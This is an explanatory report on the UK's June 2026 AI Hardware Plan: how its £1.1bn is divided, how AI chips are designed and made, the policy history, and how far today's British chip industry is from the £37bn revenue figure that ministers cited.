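# How the UK's £1.1bn AI Hardware Plan Divides Its Money, and the £37bn Chip Industry It Is Meant to Build

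## What the plan is and how AI chips are designed, made and used

The UK AI Hardware Plan is a government policy paper about the chips, and the components around them, that artificial intelligence runs on. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it on 8 June 2026, and Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, announced it the same day at London Tech Week. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) gives the total as "over £1.1 billion" of public and private investment. The Reuters report *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (Sandle, Tabahriti and Young, 2026) converted that to $1.47bn.

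About two thirds of the money, £750m, pays for one supercomputer, due to open in 2030. The rest goes to research grants, test facilities, training for engineers, and a venture capital fund for hardware startups. DSIT set aside no money for a fab, a factory that makes chips. The closest it came was to promise a "trusted network" of outside manufacturers who would make British designs, but it gave no budget for this.

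DSIT's definition of AI hardware starts with processors but also includes the memory and optical links that hold and move data, the sensors that feed a robot or a car, and the power electronics that supply the whole machine. In the launch press release, the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, ministers estimated that 5% of a trillion-dollar world market for AI chips would bring Britain $50bn (about £37bn) a year. Control was a second motive for Kendall, who said in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* that five companies now hold 70% of the world's AI computing power.

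### From an idea to a working machine

British debate about chips tends to confuse the business of designing them with that of manufacturing them. The Council for Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts that advises the government, tried to distinguish the two in the summer of 2025. Its *Advice on building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* compares the designer to an architect, who produces detailed drawings, and the manufacturer to the building firm that works from them.

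The design of a new AI chip starts with its architecture. Engineers decide how many arithmetic units it will have, how much memory will sit beside them, how data will travel between the two, and how many bits each number will take up. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists number formats from 16 bits down to 4, and the shorter ones save memory, data traffic and energy. Since a chip can take years to develop, engineers must base these decisions on a guess about which AI models people will be running when it goes on sale.

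The next stage is detailed design, in which engineers use electronic design automation software from companies such as Cadence and Synopsys to turn the architecture into circuits. They can also license ready-made parts of the chip from a firm such as Arm, in Cambridge. The future manufacturer supplies a process design kit, which contains the rules and component models for one manufacturing process, so a young company has to choose its manufacturer long before it has anything to make. The engineers then simulate the circuits repeatedly to find mistakes, because the chip can't be rewired after it is made. The Council allows about 100 people for each design, including those who check the circuits and those who write the lowest level of software.

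At tape-out, the company sends the finished design to the factory. The factory first makes patterned plates called masks, then shines light through them to print the circuit, layer by layer, onto a silicon disc called a wafer. Masks for an advanced process are expensive, so startups often begin with a multi-project wafer, on which several customers share a production run and its cost. Fixing an error found after tape-out can require new masks and another long wait.

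Companies that design chips nearly always have them made in another company's factory. Most chip companies once manufactured their own designs. That began to change in 1987 with Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which had heavy backing from the Taiwanese state and was the first company to do nothing but make chips to other companies' designs. Such a manufacturer is called a foundry, and its customers are called fabless. Nvidia and AMD are fabless, and Apple, Google and Amazon also have foundries make their chips. Intel and Samsung are the main companies that still both design and manufacture chips. A British startup with a few dozen engineers can in principle use the same factories as Nvidia, but the Council warned that masks, shared wafers, software licences and design kits may cost more than a startup can afford when it negotiates alone.

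After manufacture comes packaging. The manufacturer cuts the wafer into individual chips and mounts them in a housing that connects them to the outside world. For most of today's AI processors the package also holds several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM: memory chips piled on top of one another right beside the processor, so that data has only a short way to go. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, count eight such stacks on each chip of Nvidia's Rubin generation. The two authors, both at Google, also found that a given amount of HBM cost about 35% more in 2025 than in 2023, in a period when ordinary memory was getting cheaper. (In 2026 a surge in demand pushed up the price of every kind.)

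The packaged chip goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server, and the server into a rack with cooling and network links, all of which add considerably to the cost. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates sales of the leading AI chips, cautions in *AI Chip Sales* that chip prices exclude the substantial cost of servers and buildings, and that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

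Software is the last step, though a sensible company starts on it early. Engineers have to write programs that translate an AI model into instructions for the particular chip and divide the model among many chips when it is too big for one. Ma and Patterson write that "hardware advantages are irrelevant if it's too hard for software to use," referring to designs that put small processors inside memory chips. These designs move data very fast, but programmers must first cut a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to communicate, and large language models are hard to divide this way.

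The Council for Science and Technology estimated that designing a leading-edge chip costs $50m to $100m, manufacturing it about $100m, and building a fab about $20bn. These are round figures, and the Council gives no production volume for the manufacturing figure, so it is most safely read as the cost of getting one design into production. Even so, the gap between chip and fab costs is large enough to explain most of how the plan is structured. At the exchange rate in the Reuters report, the entire £1.1bn would cover about 7% of the cost of a fab, or the design and manufacture of roughly seven to ten chips.

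### Training, inference and the opening for new designs

AI models require two kinds of computation, training and inference. In training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, over weeks of computation on many linked chips. In inference, the finished model answers users' questions, and users expect each answer within seconds. Each version of a model is trained once but runs inference every time someone uses it, which is why Ma and Patterson argue that the cost of inference determines whether AI is profitable.

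Graphics processing units, or GPUs, do most of the work of both training and running AI models. They were first made for drawing images. *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026), from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, explains that they perform thousands of calculations at the same time. This suits training, which consists of enormous numbers of multiplications that don't depend on one another's results. AI companies then mostly used the same kind of chip to serve their models to the public, perhaps in a smaller version or in smaller numbers. The Council described a market in which one supplier, which must be Nvidia, had a 90% share and a gross margin of 75%, and thought that position unsustainable. Many governments and startups hope the Council is right, which is a reason to examine the technical argument closely.

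The argument rests on how a language model answers a prompt. It first reads the whole prompt at once, in a phase called prefill. Like training, prefill involves a lot of parallel arithmetic, which GPUs do well. In the next phase, called decode, the model writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For every token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts the useful work at only about two arithmetic operations per byte of weights fetched. A GPU can do far more than two in the time a byte takes to arrive, so most of its arithmetic units are idle during decode.

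Suppose a model has 400 gigabytes of weights and uses all of them for every token. Suppose also that the memory delivers 16,000 gigabytes a second, roughly the speed of eight stacks of the newest HBM on Ma and Patterson's figures. One user can then receive at most 16,000 ÷ 400 = 40 tokens a second, even if the number of arithmetic units is doubled.

Operators get round this in part by answering many users together, so that one read from memory serves several answers. But each conversation also stores its own data in memory, called the key-value cache, which grows with the conversation's length and can't be shared with other users' answers. Many recent models add to the problem by writing out a long chain of reasoning before the first word the user sees. Memory capacity is a problem as well as speed. A buyer may need several GPUs just to hold one of the largest models, and must pay for all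 their arithmetic units. The imbalance between arithmetic and memory has also been growing for a long time. Between 2012 and 2022, by Ma and Patterson's count, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth 17-fold.

A chip designed for decode alone can devote less silicon to arithmetic and more to memory or fast links between chips. Ma and Patterson wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet designed a GPU, or a Google Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), solely for running large language models. They cited projections that yearly sales of inference chips will grow four- to sixfold over five to eight years. DSIT is targeting this opportunity, as are British companies including Fractile, Olix and Lumai, an Oxford firm whose processors compute with light.

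Google's TPU is good evidence that a chip other than a GPU can succeed at scale. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025, and attributes this to its TPUs. This is weaker evidence that a startup could succeed, because Google designed the TPU for its own data centres and so had a guaranteed customer from the first day. The large majority of the world's AI computing power also comes from chips designed by five very large companies: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

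The nearest precedents for a British newcomer are Cerebras and Groq, two American startups that tackled this problem about a decade ago. They filled their chips with SRAM, a very fast kind of memory that sits next to the arithmetic units, and used no external memory. They were right about bandwidth but misjudged how large language models would become. When the models outgrew the SRAM, the chips had already been made, and both companies had to add external memory. Another change in models could cause a similar problem. Ma and Patterson point out that diffusion models, which generate a whole output in one go and then refine it, need more arithmetic but put no extra strain on memory. If text generation moved that way, a chip built around decode would be poorly suited to the work.

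*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* concludes more generally that no single architecture is best for all inference work, because designs must trade bandwidth against capacity and specialisation against flexibility. This leaves room for newcomers, but also suggests that many of them will win only part of the market. It is also the reason for building a heterogeneous supercomputer, which combines several kinds of chip and gives each the work it does best.

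### The public bodies and the change of government

Six public bodies are important for tracing the money. DSIT wrote the plan and held the budget for the supercomputer. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, is helping to design the grants for chip companies. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, set up the Scaling Inference Lab, where companies try out new hardware on real AI workloads. The British Business Bank, a state-owned bank that invests in smaller companies, often through private funds, is backing the plan's venture fund. The Sovereign AI Fund, launched in April 2026 with £500m, invests directly in British AI companies. In *Sovereign AI Unit*, a minister's answer to Parliament, Narayan (2025) said that the unit behind the fund would also help them through procurement and with access to data, talent and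 computing power. The UK Semiconductor Centre is responsible for coordinating the industry and assembling the network of foundries, for which the plan states no sum.

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, six weeks after the plan was published. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, announced that other departments would take over DSIT's work. This ended DSIT, which Rishi Sunak had created only in 2023, according to Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. The business department became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade and took on semiconductors, the public AI supercomputers and Sovereign AI, while AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at DSIT since September 2025, became minister for AI in both departments on 20 July, according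 to the UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*.

The plan Burnham inherited fitted an aim he had set out in his speech outside Downing Street, "using public procurement to back British industry", because it involves buying chips from British startups. Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* quotes the line. The new government kept the plan and its £1.1bn total. By 8 December, ministers were presenting it as part of their own programme of reindustrialisation in the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026).

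## How the government came to back AI chip design, 2023 to April 2026

Current British chip policy began with a strategy that Rishi Sunak's government published on 19 May 2023. It covered the whole semiconductor industry, with AI as one intended use alongside quantum computing and telecoms. By April 2026 a different government was promising a plan for AI hardware alone.

### The 2023 strategy

The UK government's *National semiconductor strategy* (2023) promised up to £200m for 2023–25 and up to £1bn over the coming decade. Ministers wanted to expand the British industry, limit shortages like those of the pandemic, and stop hostile states acquiring sensitive technology. To grow the industry, they chose to focus on research, chip design and compound semiconductors, where they thought Britain was already strong. Compound semiconductors are made from two or more elements instead of pure silicon.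 Gallium nitride, for example, suits power electronics, and indium phosphide suits devices that send data as light. The Council for Science and Technology estimates that pure silicon accounts for 80–90% of the world's chips.

Ministers decided against large silicon fabs because companies had told them that Britain had better opportunities than trying to rival East Asia. Startups would instead get a pilot incubator and help with design tools and prototypes.

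Ministers didn't yet have much reason to single out AI. They published a forecast by the Dutch equipment maker ASML that sales of chips for servers, data centres and storage would rise from $100bn in 2022 to $249bn in 2030. The 2030 figure would be less than a quarter of all chip sales, and only a little more than sales of chips for smartphones.

Most of the criticism was about the money. The BBC's *Critics say £1bn for UK chip industry not enough* compared it with $52bn of support in the United States and €43bn in the European Union. Simon Thomas, who runs the graphene chip company Paragraf, called the strategy "flaccid", and in Free Malaysia Today's *UK’s £1bil chip support plan gets cool response* (2023) he called the sum "nothing but a rounding error". Graphcore, a Bristol company that designed AI chips, used the word "modest". But Arm's chief executive welcomed the strategy, and Tim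 Pullen of IQE, a British chip company, thought it was a step in the right direction.

The comparison with America and Europe is a little unfair, because both were paying to strengthen manufacturing, which costs far more than design. Gaurav Gupta, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, made a more damaging criticism, telling the BBC that £1bn was fine for research but "insignificant" for competing with the likes of Nvidia and AMD. Both companies design chips and leave the manufacturing to others, which is the business ministers had chosen to favour. Funding was also slow. Almost three years later, Policy@Manchester (2026), the University of Manchester's policy unit, was still calling for "a faster funding rollout".

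### Two sales to foreign buyers

Graphcore was once the closest Britain had to an Nvidia rival. Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles founded it in 2016, and by 2020 investors valued it at $2.8bn. A deal with Microsoft fell through in 2022, and the American investor Sequoia wrote off its entire stake the next year. Graphcore had been looking for a buyer since February 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics' *SoftBank acquires British AI chip designer Graphcore*, and in July it announced its sale to SoftBank, the Japanese group that already owned most of Arm.

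Neither side disclosed the price. The BBC's *Pioneering British AI chip designer bought by Japanese firm* gave a reported figure of $500m, which Toon told journalists was wrong. Semafor's *SoftBank acquires UK chipmaker Graphcore as it pushes into AI* (2024) cited a Wall Street Journal figure of more than $600m. The price was probably less than the nearly $700m that investors had put in, according to sources cited in Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024). Employees who held ordinary shares got nothing.

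Toon blamed a shortage of capital. He said Graphcore had reached 500 people but was competing with companies that had tens of thousands working on the same thing. He also hoped SoftBank would help it reach big customers, which it had found hard to win. Former employees had told Sifted that the company made poor commercial and technical decisions while the AI market moved away from its product. The difference matters for policy because a government could have supplied some capital and customers if Graphcore lacked them, but a government order would have done much less if the chip didn't suit the market.

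Alphawave, which had headquarters in London and Toronto, specialised in the high-speed wired connections that carry data in and between servers. Qualcomm, the American chip company, announced in June 2025 that it would buy Alphawave. ITPro's *Qualcomm completes $2.4 billion Alphawave Semi acquisition* reported the completion, and Verdict put the value at about $2.4bn (£1.79bn). The deal closed a quarter early, before the end of 2025, and Alphawave's chief executive took charge of Qualcomm's data centre business. The sale looks much less like a rescue than like a large company paying well for technology it wanted.

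Commentators nevertheless tend to list the two sales together. The Edge Singapore did so in June 2026, adding Arm's 2023 decision to list its shares in New York. The Next Web's *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* presented the loss of both companies as the reason the government wants to become a customer. Ministers have usually been less specific. Peter Kyle, technology secretary when SoftBank bought Graphcore, called the deal a "welcome end to the uncertainty" but also a reminder that Britain had work to do. The government approved the deal after a national security review. In the foreword to DSIT's June 2026 plan, Kendall complained that British breakthroughs are too often "commercialised elsewhere", without naming anyone.

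In Graphcore's case, at least, Britain lost ownership and future profits more than it lost engineers. The headquarters stayed in Bristol. In November 2025 the UK government's *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment* reported that Graphcore and SoftBank would open a new laboratory there and double their headcount to 750.

### The Council's advice of July 2025

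The Council for Science and Technology sent the government its advice on AI chips a month after Qualcomm announced its purchase. Professor Nick McKeown led the work. The people the Council consulted included officials or executives of Arm, ARIA and the British Business Bank, each of which would have a role in the June 2026 plan.

Britain's chip industry is small and specialised, and the Council thought it unlikely ever to catch up with the leaders by trying to do everything. It argued that the government should concentrate on whichever part of the market was growing fastest. The forecasts it used had the whole chip market growing by 8% a year, from $625bn in 2024 to $1 trillion in 2030. Power chips would grow by about 4% a year, optoelectronic chips, which convert between light and electricity, by about 7%, and AI chips by 30%. AI chips would bring in more than half of all chip revenue by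 2030.

If AI chips account for over $500bn of a $1 trillion market in 2030, the rest of the market will be worth less than $500bn. Assuming AI chip sales grow by 30% a year to reach that level, the rest was worth roughly $520bn in 2024. AI would therefore supply all the industry's growth, while the rest would stand still or shrink. The Council took the 30% rate from commercial market research firms, and ministers had published a far lower forecast for data centre chips only two years before. But the Council's ranking doesn't depend on the exact rate, because AI could grow at half that speed and still be well ahead of the other categories.

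The Council's other reason was dependence on one supplier. The government was encouraging companies to build very large data centres in "AI Growth Zones", and the Council warned that without British chips they would fill with GPUs from a single dominant company. It expected that company's market share to fall eventually, and wanted Britain to have something to sell when that happened. It also wanted a more secure supply for business and the armed forces at a time of tariffs and export restrictions. The supply argument is only half complete, because the Council also recommended that Britain stay fabless. Using British-designed chips made in Taiwan would make the country less dependent on Nvidia, but it would still rely on Taiwanese factories.

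The Council proposed a target of 50 new AI chip products in five years. These could include memory, packaging and connections between chips as well as processors. Work by foreign companies' design centres in Britain would qualify, so Graphcore still counts. The target was ambitious, since the Council could name only one British AI chip startup, Fractile, and wrote that there were "very few" others. By its estimates, 50 leading-edge chips would cost $2.5bn to $5bn to design and another $5bn to get into production. Many of the products would be simpler and cheaper, but private investors would clearly have to provide most of the money. The Council also estimated that British universities would have to train far more chip designers, about 12,000 in five years.

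The Council suggested that DSIT consider giving compound materials lower priority to make room for AI chips. This was its sharpest break with the 2023 strategy, which had listed them as one of three national strengths. It made an exception for optoelectronics because it expected the copper cables that now connect most servers within a rack to become too slow for AI data centres. It expected short optical links to replace them and eventually sit in the same package as the processor. Southampton's Optoelectronics Research Centre already had a local industry around it.

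The Council wanted each public funder to support a particular stage of a company's development. Innovate UK, which gives grants to businesses, would fund the riskiest early ventures. The Sovereign AI Unit and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund would invest next, when a startup has to pay for engineers, design software and its first shared wafers. The British Business Bank would help with tape-out and growth, and would back private funds that promised to put a minimum share of their money into British semiconductors. The National Wealth Fund, which makes large infrastructure investments, would pay for shared facilities such as advanced packaging. The Council also sharply criticised the existing Catapults, the publicly backed centres meant to help companies develop products. It reported that their services were often expensive and slow, and said ministers should be "bold" in cutting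 funds for facilities that didn't work.

### From testing chips to buying them

The Council's six recommendations did not include the government buying chips. That idea developed separately, through the government's plans for its own computers. In the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), also published in July, ministers committed up to £2bn by 2030 to public computing. More than £1bn of this was for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public AI supercomputers, whose capacity would rise from 21 to 420 AI exaflops. (One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) Up to £750m was for a scientific supercomputer in Edinburgh, a separate project from the £750m machine in the June 2026 plan.

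Ministers described how this spending could help British chip companies. A startup would first test its hardware in a national supercomputing centre. The government might then buy some for public use, and if it worked well, private operators could install it in large numbers in an AI Growth Zone. Ministers reserved part of the AIRR for new kinds of chip, but didn't say how much. Public buyers often set performance criteria with existing products in mind, which can exclude an unusual design before anyone has tried it. UKRI would therefore assemble a library of real research workloads for comparing old and new hardware. The "ideal end state" was a whole Growth Zone running on British-designed chips, systems and software.

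On 20 November 2025, the government moved closer to placing an order when it offered to be a "first customer" for British AI hardware startups. It offered up to £100m for an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a product that isn't yet on sale if it meets an agreed specification. The offer was subject to due diligence, a condition ministers repeated in a statement to Parliament four days later (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In the same package, the government named the venture capitalist James Wise as chair of the Sovereign AI Unit and welcomed a London data centre from Groq, backed by around £100m. British inference startups would have to compete with Groq.

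### Kendall's promise of a plan

By early 2026 ministers were talking about control at least as much as growth. In January Kendall said that AI was "far too important a technology to depend entirely on other countries" (quoted in The Edge Singapore). Kendall expanded on this on 28 April in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026), a speech to the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. In it Kendall said that the five largest holders of AI computing power had increased their combined share from about 60% to 70% in a year, and promised an AI Hardware Plan for June.

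Kendall said that for Britain, AI sovereignty meant "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience in key national strategic priorities". Like ministers in the Compute Roadmap, she rejected the view, held in some countries, that it means building everything themselves, from power stations to applications. Britain would keep using the best foreign technology but try to become an "indispensable partner" by backing British companies in areas of strength and working with other middle-sized powers. The reasoning is that a country has some leverage over others that need its products, as the Netherlands does through ASML, whose machines are essential to advanced fabs. Even if British companies won the 5% of the market that Kendall hoped for, Britain's leverage would depend on whether their customers could easily buy from someone else.

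Kendall then rejected as "defeatism" the view that it is too late to challenge the United States or China in AI chips, and gave two main reasons. The first was that Britain had produced the first programmable computer, the first electronic memory and the first parallel computer, as well as Arm. This isn't very persuasive, because the Council had used almost the same list nine months earlier to show how far the industry had declined, and had added that most of Arm's staff now work outside Britain. Her second reason was that different AI tasks are coming to use different hardware, which creates openings for new companies. This is a much better argument, and it rests on the technical case for specialised inference chips.

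DSIT published the plan six weeks later. It had taken up some of the Council's recommendations and passed over others.

| The Council's recommendation | What DSIT did in the June 2026 plan |
|---|---|
| 1. Train more chip designers, with bursaries and a national course | Adopted in part: more bursaries and a new doctoral centre, but no national course |
| 2. Expand training in optoelectronics | Left out as a separate scheme, though DSIT lists photonics as a British strength |
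| 3. Set joint objectives with the Ministry of Defence | Left out: DSIT discusses defence as a possible customer only |
| 4. Coordinate public investment and give slower-growing areas less | Adopted in part: a single route from research to growth, but no explicit downgrade for compound materials |
| 5. Give small companies affordable access to facilities | Adopted in part: a Catapult refocused on AI hardware, but no published measures of success for the UK Semiconductor Centre |
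| 6. Negotiate access to foreign foundries and design tools | Changed: a network of manufacturing partners, with no commitment to use trade agreements |

DSIT also left out the target of 50 products in five years and set no other target for how many chips British companies should bring to market.

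## The £37bn figure and how far it is from today's industry

The £37bn a year that journalists attached to the plan comes from one sentence in Kendall's April 2026 speech, not from the plan itself. Kendall put the world market for AI chips at a trillion dollars and said that "if Britain could secure just 5% of this market", it would bring in $50bn (about £37bn) and tens of thousands of well-paid jobs. Ministers reused the sentence almost word for word in the launch press release. John Browne, a former chief executive of BP, had proposed the 5% share in November 2025. Kendall didn't explain why Britain might win 5% rather than 2% or 10%.

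The £37bn figure is a fair conversion of $50bn. Reuters' conversion of the plan's total implies a June exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound, which makes $50bn a little over £37bn. In the launch press release, the UK government equated £320m with $440m, or $1.375 to the pound, which would give about £36bn.

Journalists turned the figure into a government goal. After the April speech, The Stack's *UK gov't teases new "AI hardware plan"* reported that the government planned to build a chip industry with £37bn of revenue. The day before the launch, The Next Web called this the government's aim. The business publication Raconteur then added a 2030 deadline that ministers had not given, and its heading changed the $50bn to £50bn.

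DSIT's plan aims to build globally competitive AI hardware companies in the UK, get British technology into as many AI systems as possible, and make the country one of the best places to develop such hardware. None of these aims has a numerical target or a deadline, so the £37bn is best read as an illustration of what success might be worth. No department has promised to reach that figure or is required to report progress towards it.

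### Two forecasts of a trillion dollars

Officials have used the $1 trillion figure for two different markets. In the plan it is the value of all semiconductors by 2030, including those in cars, phones and washing machines, while in Kendall's speech and the press release it is the value of AI chips alone in the early 2030s.

The forecast for all semiconductors comes from the consultancy McKinsey, according to a footnote in the PDF version of DSIT's plan. The Council for Science and Technology had used the same McKinsey article, which it dated to 2022. Ministers gave no source for the AI forecast, but the Council's numbers give a similar figure. If AI chip sales start at $500bn in 2030, half of the Council's forecast for the whole market, and grow by 30% a year, they reach $650bn in 2031, $845bn in 2032 and $1.1 trillion in 2033.

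Newer forecasts are far higher. In December 2025, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), which compiles the industry's sales figures, forecast in *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025) that the whole market would reach just under $1 trillion in 2026. Six months later, WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026) raised the forecast to $1.51 trillion, six days before DSIT published a plan with a figure of "over $1 trillion by 2030". In August, Gartner (2026) forecast $1.56 trillion for 2026 and $1.94 trillion for 2027. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade was still using $1 trillion by 2030 in December.

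The AI forecast now looks cautious too. Gartner expects AI data centres to account for 36.5% of chip revenue in 2026, or about $570bn, and for more than 53% by 2030. Even if the chip market stopped growing after 2027, 53% of it would be just over $1 trillion. Gartner's category may not match what ministers meant by AI chips, but a trillion-dollar market by 2030 is at least plausible.

This helps Britain less than it might seem, because most of the new money is going to companies that make memory. Gartner expects memory revenue to rise from $220bn in 2025 to $837bn in 2026, an increase that accounts for 83% of the market's growth. It expects revenue from all other chips to rise by only 22%. Much of the increase in memory revenue reflects higher prices, which could fall again. None of the British startups that DSIT names in the plan sells memory chips, and those whose products need a lot of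 memory will have to pay the higher prices.

The Council included memory in its definition of AI chip products, which makes a 5% share of the market harder to reach for British companies that sell no memory. Gartner forecasts that memory will make up 54% of the whole chip market in 2026. If it made up the same share of a trillion-dollar AI chip market, those companies would have to win about 11% of the rest to earn $50bn.

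### What British chip companies earn now

The UK government's *Semiconductor Sector Study 2026* (2026), led by the consultancy Perspective Economics for DSIT, is the best official measure of the British industry. It estimates, using accounts mostly from 2024/25, that companies specialising in semiconductors earned about £10.6bn in Britain and employed about 16,350 people.

A longer version, the UK government's *UK Semiconductor Sectoral Analysis* (2026), describes the researchers' method. They gathered company accounts, website text and 94 survey responses, used large language models to sort the companies by activity, and checked the results by hand. To count as "dedicated", a company had to specialise in designing or making semiconductors, or in supplying materials only to that industry, and have at least one technical employee in Britain. Makers of chip-manufacturing equipment also qualified.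 The £10.6bn excludes the revenue of another 408 "diversified" companies, which do some semiconductor work among other things. The UK government deleted this version on 2 September because it was out of date, and put the remaining chapters on the web instead, so its finer details need some caution.

Some of the published numbers don't agree. The summary lists 705 companies, but its 295 dedicated and 408 diversified companies add up to 703. The launch press release lists 297 dedicated companies, which would make 705. The press release also gives revenue growth as 9% and employment growth as 7%, while the summary gives 7% for revenue and 9% for employment. The £10.6bn figure is the same everywhere.

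Growth has been slow. Among companies the researchers could compare over time, revenue rose 7% in two years, or about 3.5% a year, from £9.6bn in 2022/23 to £10.3bn in 2024/25. Another £0.3bn of revenue comes from companies the researchers added to their list, many of which were not new businesses. World semiconductor sales grew by about 39% between 2022 and 2025, to $796bn (about £584bn). British revenue equals about 1.8% of world sales, compared with about 2% in the UK government's *Semiconductor sector study* of 2024.

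A few large companies account for 73% of the revenue, up from about 66% in the previous study. One of them, Arm, accounts for almost a quarter of the total, or roughly £2.6bn, according to an endnote in the June version. About half of the revenue belongs to companies with headquarters abroad, so Arm earns about as much as all the other UK-headquartered companies combined. The 215 companies with fewer than 50 employees earned about £740m in total.

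### How fast the industry would have to grow

On current trends, the government expects the sector's revenue to reach about £14bn in 2030, or about £17bn with high growth. TechWorks, a trade association that worked on the study, used the higher figure in its own report, *Powering Tomorrow* (2026), writing that revenue "could exceed £17 billion by 2030". The annual growth that each figure requires, from £10.6bn in 2025, is as follows.

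| Revenue | Year reached | Multiple of today's revenue | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| £14bn (current trends) | 2030 | 1.3 | 5.7% |
| £17bn (high growth) | 2030 | 1.6 | 9.9% |
| £37bn | 2030 | 3.5 | 28% |
| £37bn | 2032 | 3.5 | 20% |

Even £17bn, less than half of £37bn, would be hard to reach. The £9.6bn baseline came with a high-growth scenario of 8% a year, the average growth of 40 companies over the previous decade. Revenue has since grown more slowly, so the industry now needs to grow almost 10% a year to reach £17bn.

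A growth rate of 28% is slightly below the Council's growth forecast for AI chips worldwide, so a company already selling them could achieve it while losing a little market share. But few British companies sell AI chips, and the industry as a whole has been growing at about an eighth of that rate. Almost half of the companies that answered the survey expected to grow by more than 20% a year for the next three years, but small companies can do that without changing the total much. If the 215 smallest increased their revenue tenfold, they would add less than £7bn of the £26bn needed.

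That £26bn is about ten times what Arm now earns in Britain. Arm has mostly sold designs, collecting licence fees and a royalty on each chip, but it has now begun to produce its own chips. A company that sells a finished chip records the whole price as revenue, so Arm could raise the total faster than any startup, though it is also the company that least needs the plan's help.

All these sums are rough because the £37bn would come from AI chips alone, while the £10.6bn covers every kind of chip, plus wafers and factory equipment. The study has no separate figure for AI. If we assume, purely for illustration, that a quarter of today's revenue comes from AI hardware, that part would have to grow by about 46% a year to reach £37bn in 2032.

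The result also depends on where companies record their sales. If a team in Bristol designs a chip that a Taiwanese foundry makes and an American or Japanese parent company sells, little of the revenue might appear in British accounts. The researchers had to lower their estimate of Qualcomm's UK revenue for a similar reason. The problem could become more common, since several companies told them that successful British fabless businesses tend to be bought before they grow large. Ministers wrote of "revenue to the UK" without saying whether they meant sales recorded in Britain or sales of anything British engineers designed.

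Revenue also overstates what the country would gain. Today's industry adds about £7.5bn of value to the economy on revenue of £10.6bn, a high proportion that is probably due largely to design and licensing. A company selling finished AI chips must pay a foundry, and often a memory maker, from each sale. Even with the 75% gross margin that the Council attributed to the dominant supplier, production would cost $12.5bn of the $50bn, and most of that would go abroad.

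The promise of tens of thousands of jobs is consistent with the £37bn revenue figure. At today's ratio of about £650,000 of revenue per employee, a £37bn industry would employ about 57,000 people, 41,000 more than now. But DSIT expects a shortage of 10,400 workers by 2030 if the industry grows by just 7% a year, so hiring enough people could be as hard as finding customers.

Outsiders will find it difficult to follow progress. The UK government intends to repeat the sector study every three years, which would mean new editions in about 2029 and 2032. People in the industry consulted by the researchers had asked for something firmer, with detailed objectives and targets over three to five years.

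### Whether £1.1bn is too little to matter

Doubts about the scale of British support predate the plan. In March, Goodacre (2026) asked in *Britain's chip strategy* whether the country's approach to chips had "enough punch". The support looks very small beside what the largest technology companies spend. Gartner forecasts that the world will spend about $1.6bn a day on chips for AI data centres in 2026, with a handful of very large companies doing most of the buying. The whole £1.1bn plan, which is spread over several years, would cover slightly less than one day of that spending.

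But this compares the plan with what customers spend on finished chips. A new supplier only has to pay to design a chip and have it made, which by the Council's estimates costs at most about a hundredth as much as a fab. Fractile recently raised $220m from investors, enough to develop about one leading-edge chip. Experts in the sector study also thought Britain's best chances were in products where technical ability matters more than capital, such as inference chips, optical links and power electronics.

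British chip companies are also small enough for £1.1bn to be a lot of money. They had secured about £2.1bn in grants and investment, according to the sector study. But much of the £1.1bn won't reach them. Most of it is for one supercomputer, and DSIT did not require its chips to come from British companies, as Raconteur pointed out.

The fabless model makes it cheaper to enter the chip market, but staying in it is still expensive. Graphcore raised nearly $700m and, by its founder's account, still had too little. A chip company has to write software, design a successor before its first product goes out of date, and often pay its manufacturer before its customers pay for the chips. An industry selling $50bn of chips a year and spending $12.5bn to make them would need several billion dollars just to finance a few months of production.

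£1.1bn is enough to help several companies get a first product to market, which is most of what DSIT set out to do, but it is far too little to create a £37bn industry. The £400m that DSIT set aside for buying specialised chips is about 1% of what such an industry would earn in a year. DSIT acknowledges in the plan that much of the value will come from private data centres in Britain and abroad. To get anywhere near £37bn, British companies would need repeat orders from the very large technology companies whose spending far exceeds the plan's, and several of those companies already design their own AI chips.

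## How the £1.1bn was divided in June 2026

DSIT gave funding figures for most parts of the AI Hardware Plan but published no table showing how they add up to "over £1.1 billion". Some of the figures are included in larger ones, and others are for programmes outside the plan. The following reconstruction fits the total.

| Item | Sum | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputer | £750m | 67% |
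| British Business Bank's commitment to a hardware venture fund | up to £150m | 13% |
| Innovation grants and test facilities | £120m | 11% |
| Skills | £80m | 7% |
| Hardware security research | £18m | 2% |
| Total | £1,118m | 100% |

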